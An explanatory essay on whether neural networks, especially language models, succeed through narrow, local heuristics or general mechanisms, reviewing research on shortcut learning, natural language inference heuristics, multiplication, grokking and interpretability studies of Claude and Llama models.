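# Narrow, local and heuristic reasoning in neural networks, and what it means for reliability

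## What narrow and local reasoning means in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, are trained this way on text. Nobody writes down the rules such a model uses to subtract two numbers or judge whether a conclusion follows. Developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

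Researchers therefore have to work out after the fact how a model gets an answer right. It may carry out a procedure that would work for any problem of that kind, or apply a narrow rule that happens to cover this one. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the model, because a narrow rule can pass many tests and then fail on an input that looks no harder.

### The parts of a language model and the tools for studying them

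Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short numbers. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. The computation runs through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer below. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. An MLP neuron is a single number inside the MLP that grows large when a certain pattern is present and can then raise the logits of particular tokens.

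The training distribution is the mix of inputs that the training examples come from. A distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the inputs a model receives in use.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Reasoning models are language models trained further to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. According to *Think Less, Locally* (2026), these chains include hypotheses, calculations, revisions and verifications.

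To find out how a model performs a task, researchers look for a circuit, the subset of its components that carries the task out. Their main tool is activation patching. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave a model the prompt "226 − 68 =" and, partway through the computation, replaced the output of one component with the output that the same component had produced on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 then falls, or that of 38 rises, the component matters for the calculation. Once they have a candidate circuit, they switch off everything else, by setting each remaining component to its average value, and measure how much of the performance survives. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

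F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

Here NL is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit, c is the circuit running alone, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component set to its average. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes that the value depends a good deal on how it is measured. Faithfulness scores from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable.

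A probe is a small classifier trained to read information, such as the answer to a sum, from a model's internal values. Probes are easier to use than patching but also easier to misread. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* points out that a probe may learn to do the task on its own, in which case its success is weak evidence about the model. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and single attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so a claim that a neuron implements a particular rule may describe only part of what that neuron does.

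### Heuristics, shortcuts and algorithms

One way to decide whether a whole number is divisible by 4 is to answer yes if it is even and no if it is odd. This rule is right for every odd number and every multiple of 4, which together make up three quarters of all whole numbers, but wrong for 2, 6, 10 and so on. It is a heuristic, a simple rule that gives the right answer for some inputs but is not guaranteed to for others. Checking whether the last two digits form a multiple of 4 is an algorithm, because it works for every whole number.

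Now suppose every even number in the training and test data happens to be a multiple of 4. The even-number rule then scores 100% on both. It has become a shortcut, a heuristic that succeeds because of a regularity in the data and fails when that regularity is gone. The test cannot reveal this because the two rules give the same answer on every test item.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify the pictures by at least three features: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the objects were moved, which showed that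 it had learned location. The paper sorts decision rules by the data they work on. Some fail even on the training data, some work only on the training data, some also work on new data from the same distribution, and a few of those still work after the distribution shifts. Shortcuts are rules that work on new data from the same distribution but fail after a shift.

Geirhos and colleagues describe the same problem outside the laboratory, in a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal marker on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. In language, the standard example is a model that judges whether one sentence implies another by how many words they share. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*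 (2023) describes how performance can fall to chance once test designers remove that cue.

Whether a procedure counts as an algorithm in this sense depends on the range of inputs for which it works, not on whether a person would use it. A giant table of memorised sums would not qualify, even if its answers closely matched a schoolchild's. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a strategy unlike the human one must lack generality.

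### Three senses of "local"

The literature on these questions uses the word "local" for at least three different things, often without notice.

A computation can be local in the input, meaning that it uses only a small part of it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built an image classifier that looked only at patches of 33 by 33 pixels and ignored how the patches were arranged. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, its five best guesses included the right label 87.6% of the time. This accuracy shows that the task requires much less information than the whole picture contains.

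Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) made this idea exact in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* Their globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that a method must examine, beyond a count of how often each token occurs, to do non-trivially better than guessing. "Non-trivially" means that the information gained about the answer shrinks no faster than some fixed inverse power of the input length. Their main example is the cycle task. The input lists the links of a graph whose 2n points form either one ring or two separate rings of n points each, and the question is whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n, which makes the task global.

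Randomly drawn graphs do not have this property. On a version with 24 links among 24 points, a transformer exceeded 80% test accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. Evidence from the study suggests that it used shortcuts, such as counting the links at each marked point, rather than following paths.

Inferences can also be local in training, meaning that they link things the model has seen together. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" as an example. Wikipedia's pages on countries name the capital, and its pages on cities describe the climate, but a country's page rarely gives the climate of its capital. A model that learned from such pages has good statistics linking France to Paris and Paris to an oceanic climate, but poor ones linking France's capital directly to a climate.

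Finally, a rule can be local in context, meaning that it is active only for some inputs. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, that becomes strongly active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. It helps with "226 − 68 =", where the result is 158, but should play no part in "900 − 20 =", where the result is 880.

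These properties can occur separately. The subtraction neuron is narrow in context, yet its activity depends on both numbers and the minus sign, which make up nearly the whole prompt. Conversely, the patch classifier sees only small pieces of an image but treats a given patch the same way wherever it appears. The question about France is only a few words long, so the difficulty comes from the training text rather than the size of the input. In the cycle task, every training example shows the complete graph, so the training data contains everything the model needs, but the answer still depends on many links at once. A remedy for one kind of locality may therefore do nothing for another. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" connects two facts from separate pages, but it would not by itself widen the range of numbers over which a subtraction rule holds.

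### Errors, narrow rules and predictability

Three claims about a model need separate evidence: that it makes mistakes, that it gets its right answers by narrow rules, and that nobody can foresee its mistakes. Discussions of reliability often infer the second from the first, and the third from the second, without that evidence.

Mistakes are the easiest to document. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey a large literature on them. They count as a reasoning failure any response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, relevance to the context or factual correctness, and they sort failures into three types. Fundamental failures stem from the architecture or the way of training and turn up across many tasks. Application-specific limitations belong to a particular domain. Robustness issues are cases where performance looks adequate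 but changes under variations that should make no difference. The survey crosses these types with the kind of reasoning involved, as in these examples from it:

| Type of failure | Informal reasoning (everyday and social judgement) | Formal reasoning (logic, mathematics, code) | Embodied reasoning (the physical world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Earlier information disrupts recall of a later update | After training on "A is B", a model fails to infer "B is A" (the reversal curse) | A model lacks knowledge of the weight or softness of objects |
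| Application-specific | Errors about what other people believe | Failure on word problems with an unfamiliar structure | Plans that include physically impossible actions |
| Robustness | A reworded moral dilemma gets a different verdict | Reordered answer options or renamed variables change the result | The wording of an instruction changes a robot's plan |

The types overlap. Song and colleagues describe some failures, such as sensitivity to the order of information, as fundamental in origin but as robustness issues in how they appear. Much of the evidence in their survey concerns older models, from GPT-3 to o3-mini, so the table is better read as a list of the forms failures take than as a description of the newest systems. They classify failures mainly by behaviour, which is not enough to show what happened inside the model.

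*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the way that capacity shows on a given occasion. Whether a model passes or fails a single test does not settle whether it has the capacity. Millière and Rathkopf describe several ways in which a model can fail at something it has the means to do. The test may demand an unrelated skill. Hu and Frank found that models often did better when the experimenters compared the probabilities of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they asked the models which sentence was better English. The model may also lack room to compute, and succeed on the same question when it can write a longer chain of thought. Or one mechanism may interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer that learned modular addition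 (the arithmetic of clock faces) had already formed a general circuit while memorised answers still spoiled its test results.

A determined advocate could use this defence to explain away any failure. It is convincing in the grammar case because a second measurement avoids the extra demand, and in the clock-face case because researchers could inspect the circuit. Without such a check, an error is still evidence against a general method, but only weak evidence. For example, a model that tells someone to walk to a nearby car wash, leaving the car at home, may have applied a rule about short distances, or it may have had the relevant fact available and failed to use it.

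Errors caused by a narrow rule are predictable to anyone who knows the rule. If a program tests for divisibility by 4 by checking for even numbers, a person who knows this can list its mistakes in advance. The same is true of the star-and-moon network once its reliance on location is known, and of an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them, which will fail when the cow is on a beach. Someone who knows the order in which the training text gives the two parts of a fact can also foresee the reversal curse. Finding the rule is harder, and in most of these cases people found it only after the failure. A language model may also combine a great many rules, and a person with a list of them could not immediately work out their combined effect on a new input. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Communications of the ACM that people speak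 of "jagged intelligence", which "works when it works". That is a claim about what users can anticipate, and it could be true of a model with or without general mechanisms.

### Three views and where they part

If a model combines many narrow heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues conclude for arithmetic, its right answers come from the combined effect of rules that each cover some inputs. Its reliability then depends on how well those rules happen to cover the inputs it receives in use.

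Others hold that training gives networks general mechanisms. They point to cases such as modular addition, which a small transformer solved with a method based on Fourier transforms (roughly, by representing numbers as waves). On this view, errors come largely from interference, too little computation or an awkward test, and better training should remove many of them.

Prystawski and colleagues argue for the remaining view, that single inferences are local and a model reaches more distant conclusions by linking them through explicit intermediate steps. If so, reliability depends on whether the model writes the steps a problem needs and gets each one right.

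One model could fit all three descriptions in different places. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, in Communications of the ACM, describes partial models of the world working alongside shallower heuristics. But the views lead to different expectations on several questions that experiments can address:

- Does a language model add numbers by a collection of heuristics or by an algorithm?
- Does it hold a coherent world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of a domain that it uses for its predictions, or only fragments of one?
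- When a small change to a question produces a wrong answer, is a narrow rule the cause?
- Does a written chain of thought remove the limits of single inferences, or move them into the steps?
- Can people predict a model's failures from its past behaviour, and does looking inside it improve the prediction?

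## The view that models combine many narrow heuristics

The argument for this view starts from the fact that training aims to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far a network's outputs on the training examples are from the right ones. Any rule that reduces the loss serves that aim, whether or not it works on other examples. Once a simple rule handles most of the training examples, only the exceptions still add much to the loss. If there are few exceptions, a better rule would reduce the loss only slightly.

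Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons to expect networks to learn simple rules first. The loss function that developers most often use for classification tends to make a network stop learning once it has a simple predictor. The usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, also favours simple functions. More data rarely fixes this, because many of the regularities are real. Cows mostly stand on grass, so collecting more cow photographs will mostly add more pictures of cows on grass.

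A large network can hold enough narrow rules to answer most questions correctly, including new ones, so someone who sees only the answers could easily conclude that it reasons. On this view, reliance on such rules is the ordinary result of training, not a fault in it.

Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite having poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan had proposed that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one will do. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same caution with neural networks, though they accept that networks can acquire high-level abilities. Their advice is a sensible default until better evidence arrives, but it is not itself evidence that a network uses shortcuts.

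### Evidence from images and sentences

BagNet, an image classifier built by Brendel and Bethge, scores each patch of an image separately for every category and then averages the scores. With patches of only 17 by 17 pixels, its top five guesses included the right label 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet's, a well-known network from 2012. Because the scores are averaged, anyone can see how much each patch contributed. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to pose for photos holding the fish.

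BagNet's design forces it to work this way, so its success does not show that ordinary networks do the same. To test ordinary networks, Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures in a way that kept local textures but broke up overall shapes. The accuracy of the widely used network VGG-16 fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize. They also masked patches one at a time and then all together. If a network processes each patch separately, the joint effect should equal the sum of the single effects, and VGG-16's results were close to that for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the picture, and the scrambling technique does not work on them. The evidence that ordinary networks mostly add up information from separate patches is therefore good for VGG-16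 but weaker for these deeper networks.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for narrow rules in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. They suspected that models relied on three heuristics, each of which answers "yes" too readily. MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, contains far more examples that support these heuristics than examples that contradict them:

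| Heuristic | The premise is taken to imply | Example where it misleads | Supporting examples | Contradicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

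Each row's counts include those of the rows below it. Even the 261 contradicting examples are weak evidence against the lexical overlap heuristic, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. A model could handle these by adding another narrow rule about negation.

McCoy and colleagues then generated a test set called HANS, with 10,000 sentence pairs for each heuristic. Each heuristic gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The researchers trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, which was one of the best language models at the time. All four did well on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the heuristic was right. When the heuristic was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

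The concentration of the models' errors in one half of the test matters more than their low scores. If the sentences were merely difficult, the models should make errors in both halves, as people did. Crowdworkers scored 75% when the premise implied the hypothesis and 77% when it did not.

Earlier work had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects well enough to make verbs agree, yet it scored 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI had not made clear how subjects and objects affect whether one sentence implies another. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. But the added examples could also teach a new narrow rule. In one version, they left out the passive sentences that do imply their hypotheses and kept many that do not. BERT then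 got every example of the omitted kind wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never implies its hypothesis.

### Larger models and longer training

A network that picks up a narrow rule early in training may lose it later. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) tested this for word overlap in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*. They fine-tuned language models of different sizes and tested them after one pass through the training data and again after six. They measured the gap between accuracy on examples where the overlap rule is right and accuracy on examples where it misleads. One task was inference, tested on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. Another was deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, with test pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

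| Model and task | Passes through the data | Accuracy where overlap is right | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, inference | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base, inference | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, inference | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large, inference | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% |
| RoBERTa-large, same meaning | 6 | 94.8% | 23.9% |
| ELECTRA-large, same meaning | 6 | 93.7% | 42.0% |

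For BERT-base the gap shrank from 93.7 points to 18.5, but almost half of the change came from worse results on examples where the overlap rule is right. On the misleading examples, the model still did worse than guessing. It had largely stopped following the rule but hadn't found a good replacement. RoBERTa-large is much better evidence against the narrow-heuristics view. It was right on nearly all examples of both kinds, and its median gap over six training runs was only 4.2 points. The improvement barely showed up in ordinary test accuracy, which rose by only 1.5 points between the first pass and the sixth.

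The results are less encouraging for identifying questions with the same meaning. RoBERTa-large started from the same pretrained network in both tasks, but further training removed the overlap rule in natural language inference and left it largely in place for the paired questions. Neither a fixed preference for shallow rules nor a general grasp of what sentences mean would explain both results.

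Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from rare examples. Fewer than 0.1% of the inference training pairs contradict the overlap rule, so a model has very few cases from which to learn that the rule can fail. They support this explanation with the finding that larger pretrained models were 15 to 33% better than smaller ones at predicting the words of improbable sentences, but only 4 to 8% better on probable ones. Their study covers one heuristic in models that were already small by the standards of 2022, and it does not show that other narrow rules disappear in the same way.

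Pretraining itself also seems to begin with simple rules. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 snapshots of language models taken during training. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included two architectures other than the transformer. For words in sentences that were absent from the training data, they recorded the probability that each snapshot gave to the word that actually came next. They then tried to predict the logarithm of that probability from three quantities:

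- how common the word is;
- its 5-gram probability, an estimate from counts in the training text of how likely it is after the four words before it;
- how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words.

Every model went through the same phases during training. At first, predictions came to follow word frequency. Then frequency lost influence while 5-gram probability gained it, and after that both changed more slowly. Similarity of meaning gained influence early and kept some throughout. At the peak, the three quantities together accounted for 86 to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share then fell but stayed above half even in the largest models.

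The 98% figure comes from an early stage, when a model has learned little beyond which words are common. Common words are more likely to come next, so any good predictor will agree considerably with word statistics, however it works. Even the later figure of one half therefore does not show that half of a model's mechanism consists of these heuristics. The fit also fell most in the largest models, as they began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues infer that these models had started to use more complex cues. Their study is good evidence that simple rules come first, but much weaker evidence about what produces later abilities. Some of the early reliance on word frequency remained, since models continued to give common words more probability than the 5-gram statistics warranted.

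### Problems with many steps

The rules so far have concerned single judgements, such as a label or the next word. Long multiplication is harder for this view to explain, because a right answer seems to require many operations in the right order. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that transformers can get such answers by matching pieces of the problem to pieces they saw in training, without learning the procedure.

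Dziri and colleagues describe a problem as a computation graph, in which each point is a number and arrows run from the inputs of an operation to its result. To work out 7 × 49, a person multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6, multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and joins 34 and 3 to make 343. Each intermediate number is a point in the graph. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of operations, and its width reflects how many values a solver must keep track of at once. Longer numbers make the graph both deeper and wider. Dziri and colleagues use the same description for logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and for the task of choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two that are next to each other.

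Without special training, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT 55%. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering every size up to a limit. It was almost perfect on new problems of those sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. When trained to write out every step, it was again nearly perfect inside the range but failed completely on problems with deeper or wider computation graphs. Training for far longer, up to 60 passes through the data, did not help either. The models tested were available in early 2023, before reasoning models, so these figures don't show how accurate current systems are.

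A sharp drop outside the training range shows that GPT-3 had not learned multiplication as an algorithm, but not what it had learned instead. To investigate that, Dziri and colleagues checked how often each partial computation in the model's written working, together with all the steps leading up to it, had occurred in the training data. These sequences had occurred significantly more often when the final answer was right than when it was wrong. This is consistent with the model assembling familiar stretches of working, but also with it using a more general procedure that had become more reliable on the parts it had practised most. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could establish only a correlation, because they had no access to the models' internal values.

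Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with the model using a general procedure. When that model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size absent from its training, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed working that contained at least one mistake. If the model had got its answers by carrying out the steps it wrote, most of these mistakes should have made the answer wrong. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it had memorised many products from its original training text, where whole multiplications are more common than the intermediate steps.

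They could also predict which parts of a wrong answer would be right. For this they used relative information gain, which measures how much of the uncertainty about one output digit disappears once certain input digits are known:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty, or entropy, of the output digit Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains when the input digits X are known. A value of 1 means that X completely determines Y. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so any number ending in 6 times any number ending in 8 ends in 8. The first digit of the product depends strongly, but not completely, on the first digits of the inputs. The models learned these patterns, which is why their wrong answers could still begin and end with the correct digits. A person who knows this can predict that errors are most likely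 in the middle digits.

*Faith and Fate* also offers a mathematical argument that long problems must go badly. Suppose a model repeats an operation, with a probability ε of an error at each step and a probability of at most c of getting back to the right value after an error. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) sₙ₋₁ + c

As n grows, the upper limit on sₙ falls towards c / (c + ε). With an error rate ε of 1% and a recovery rate c of 0.1%, it falls towards about 9%. This constraint is real, but it gives no special support to the narrow-heuristics view, because the same calculation applies to a person who understands long multiplication perfectly but slips once in a hundred steps. The limit also depends heavily on c. Dziri and colleagues take c to be small because they consider recovery by luck, when a wrong input happens to lead to the right output.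 A system that checks and corrects its work would have a much larger c, and Dziri and colleagues recommend methods that let a model refine its answers.

### The heuristics hypothesis

Dziri and colleagues treat pattern matching as a limitation. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, describes models similarly but reaches a far more optimistic conclusion. It defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function learned from the training data, such as a lookup or an if-then rule. For example, a rule might add to the evidence for "dog" when the features for dog ears and a dog snout are both present. Each layer of a network holds many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs.

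According to the post, a collection of such heuristics is a useful model of what neural networks compute, and networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. Even search and planning could consist of heuristics at a lower level. The author suggests, with less confidence, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them may be enough to reach and surpass artificial general intelligence. So one can hold this view without being pessimistic about what models can do, but it suggests that progress will be uneven, with systems becoming very good at some things while staying bad at others.

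The post cites research on a model trained to play the board game Othello, which seems to predict legal moves with a "bag of heuristics". Nikankin and colleagues use the same phrase for arithmetic in language models. But the post warns that such evidence is likely to be one-sided, because researchers can find simple rules inside networks more easily than complicated structures.

A more serious difficulty, which the author also admits, is that anything can be broken down into simple functions given enough of them, so the hypothesis is compatible with any behaviour. The author replies that the hypothesis is still falsifiable because it predicts that people will be able to understand the resulting explanation. The author guesses that a single pass through a model might involve between a thousand and a million heuristics, which other AI systems could help to sort.

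One reader replied that this claim does not follow from the rest. A computer described gate by gate is hard to understand, even though each logic gate is simple. The reader suggested limits that would give the hypothesis some content, such as each heuristic depending on fewer than five others below it and affecting fewer than five above it. The author agreed that such limits would make the hypothesis stronger but wanted to wait for more experiments before committing to any.

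Another reader argued that language models plainly do more than apply heuristics, citing results on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 13 places are by far the most common in text, so a model that had only memorised rules should do best on those. GPT-4 did unusually well on them, but it also did better on small shifts than on large ones, as would be expected if it moved along the alphabet one place at a time, with some chance of error at each step. The author replied that heuristics would produce the same results if each rule moved a letter by one place and the model could chain the rules only a limited number of times.

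That reply saves the hypothesis by stretching the word "heuristic". A rule that turns every letter into the next one is never wrong, and a model that could apply it any number of times would have an algorithm for shift ciphers. The two sides could agree on everything GPT-4 does with these ciphers and still disagree about what to call it. Reliability depends on how many times a model can chain the rule, which experiments can measure.

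## The view that training produces general mechanisms

A narrow rule works well only while its exceptions are rare. As training data become larger and more varied, each rule covers a smaller share of them, and the exceptions make up more of the loss. A network can add a special rule for every exception, but each addition uses some of its limited parameters. At some point, a single procedure that covers all the cases needs fewer parameters than the special rules combined. According to the general-mechanisms view, training then tends to find that procedure, and the network can apply it to inputs unlike anything in the training data.

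Suppose a network has to add hours on a clock with 100 hours instead of 12. It could memorise the sums, but it would need a table of 10,000 answers, one for each ordered pair of hours. It could instead learn to add by turning a hand around the dial, which would only require a way to convert hours to angles and back. On a clock with 1,000 hours, the table would grow to a million entries, but the procedure would hardly change.

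The gap in this argument is that training may never reach a compact procedure even if one exists, because training changes the parameters in small steps, each of which usually has to reduce the loss. Only experiments can settle whether training does reach one.

### Grokking and modular addition

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described a clear example of training producing a general mechanism, a small transformer that learned modular addition. The network soon got its training examples right but did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new examples rose only after much more training, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

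The final network added by rotation. If the clock has p hours, it represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number. It can then combine two numbers with a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network gives each possible answer c a score that depends on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1, neighbouring answers score almost as high, so the network adds up the scores for several values of k to make the right answer stand out. On an ordinary clock, 9 and 5 are at 270 and 150 degrees. These add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

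The procedure works for every pair of numbers, so it is an algorithm. It was already forming before the test accuracy rose. The training penalised large parameters, so storing many memorised answers incurred a large penalty.

The modular addition result shows that ordinary training can find a compact algorithm, but not that it usually does. The network learned a single task with one rule and no exceptions, and it saw the same examples repeatedly. A language model has to learn thousands of skills at once from text full of irregularities, and a general circuit for one skill competes for parameters with everything else. GPT-3 showed no comparable late improvement when Dziri and colleagues prolonged its training on multiplication, although they may have stopped too early.

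### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have worked in two steps, finding the state and then its capital, or it could have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

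Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute for the model that replaces the MLP neurons with 30 million features, units that each tend to become active for one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then traced which features strengthened which others on this prompt. Because the substitute only approximates the real model, they tested the resulting predictions by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

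Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote naming a capital, and Claude answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give an answer that was not a capital. The researchers also suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", so the step from state to capital had used whichever state it received. When the replacement was not a U.S. state, the researchers sometimes had to activate it more strongly, which suggests that this step works less readily for places that are not U.S. states.

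Lindsey and colleagues found that the Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin features, bypassing Texas, so Claude reached the right answer by a two-step route and a shortcut at the same time. They describe such parallel mechanisms as "the rule, not the exception". For instance, when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model favoured "basketball" partly because of features tied to Jordan and partly because the word "sport" made any sport a more likely answer.

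Having two routes to the same answer makes it harder to draw conclusions about reliability. For a famous city, either route may be enough. For a small town that the training text rarely mentions alongside its state capital, the shortcut may be missing, and success then depends on the two-step route. Testing only famous cities cannot show how well that route works alone. The Dallas example was also selected from the successful cases. The researchers' method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

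*ADAG* (2026) traces the same question in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After a change to the activity of a group of features labelled "Dallas Texas", the model still gave "Austin" a probability of 52.7%, ahead of "Oklahoma" at 22.1%. A direct link from Dallas to Austin could explain this result, but so could a change too weak to remove Texas completely. The circuit also contains many feature groups labelled with other states and their capitals that barely affect the answer, so it is much less tidy than a chain of three names.

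### A common format for many tasks

The Dallas experiment concerns only one question, but a general mechanism should also let other tasks use the same intermediate result. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tested this in several newer Claude models with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers at each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The J-lens translates the residual stream at an intermediate layer into words. It rests on a measurement of how a small change at that layer affects the residual stream at the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian, describes this effect. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts:

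J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying it by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that, in a typical context, the current internal state makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The averaging filters out effects specific to one prompt.

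Each token has its own direction in the residual stream. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time. The J-space is the set of internal states that can be produced by adding together so few directions, with none subtracted. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal values, and carries recognisable content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.

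The researchers compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. According to this theory, many specialised brain processes work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read from.

One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" scored highly in the intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and left the rest of the internal state unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, these swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

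Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17%, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number. If the animal swap had worked only because the spider direction already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space was responsible. For 90 prompts, they built a representation of the intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space gave the matching answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's J-space values fixed while swapping the remainder, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

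In the most direct test of whether different questions use a shared representation, researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of France with that of China in prompts that asked for the capital, the language and the continent. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that if Claude stored a separate copy of the country for each type of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. In the full test, with 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Claude therefore does share representations across questions, but less reliably than the France example suggests.

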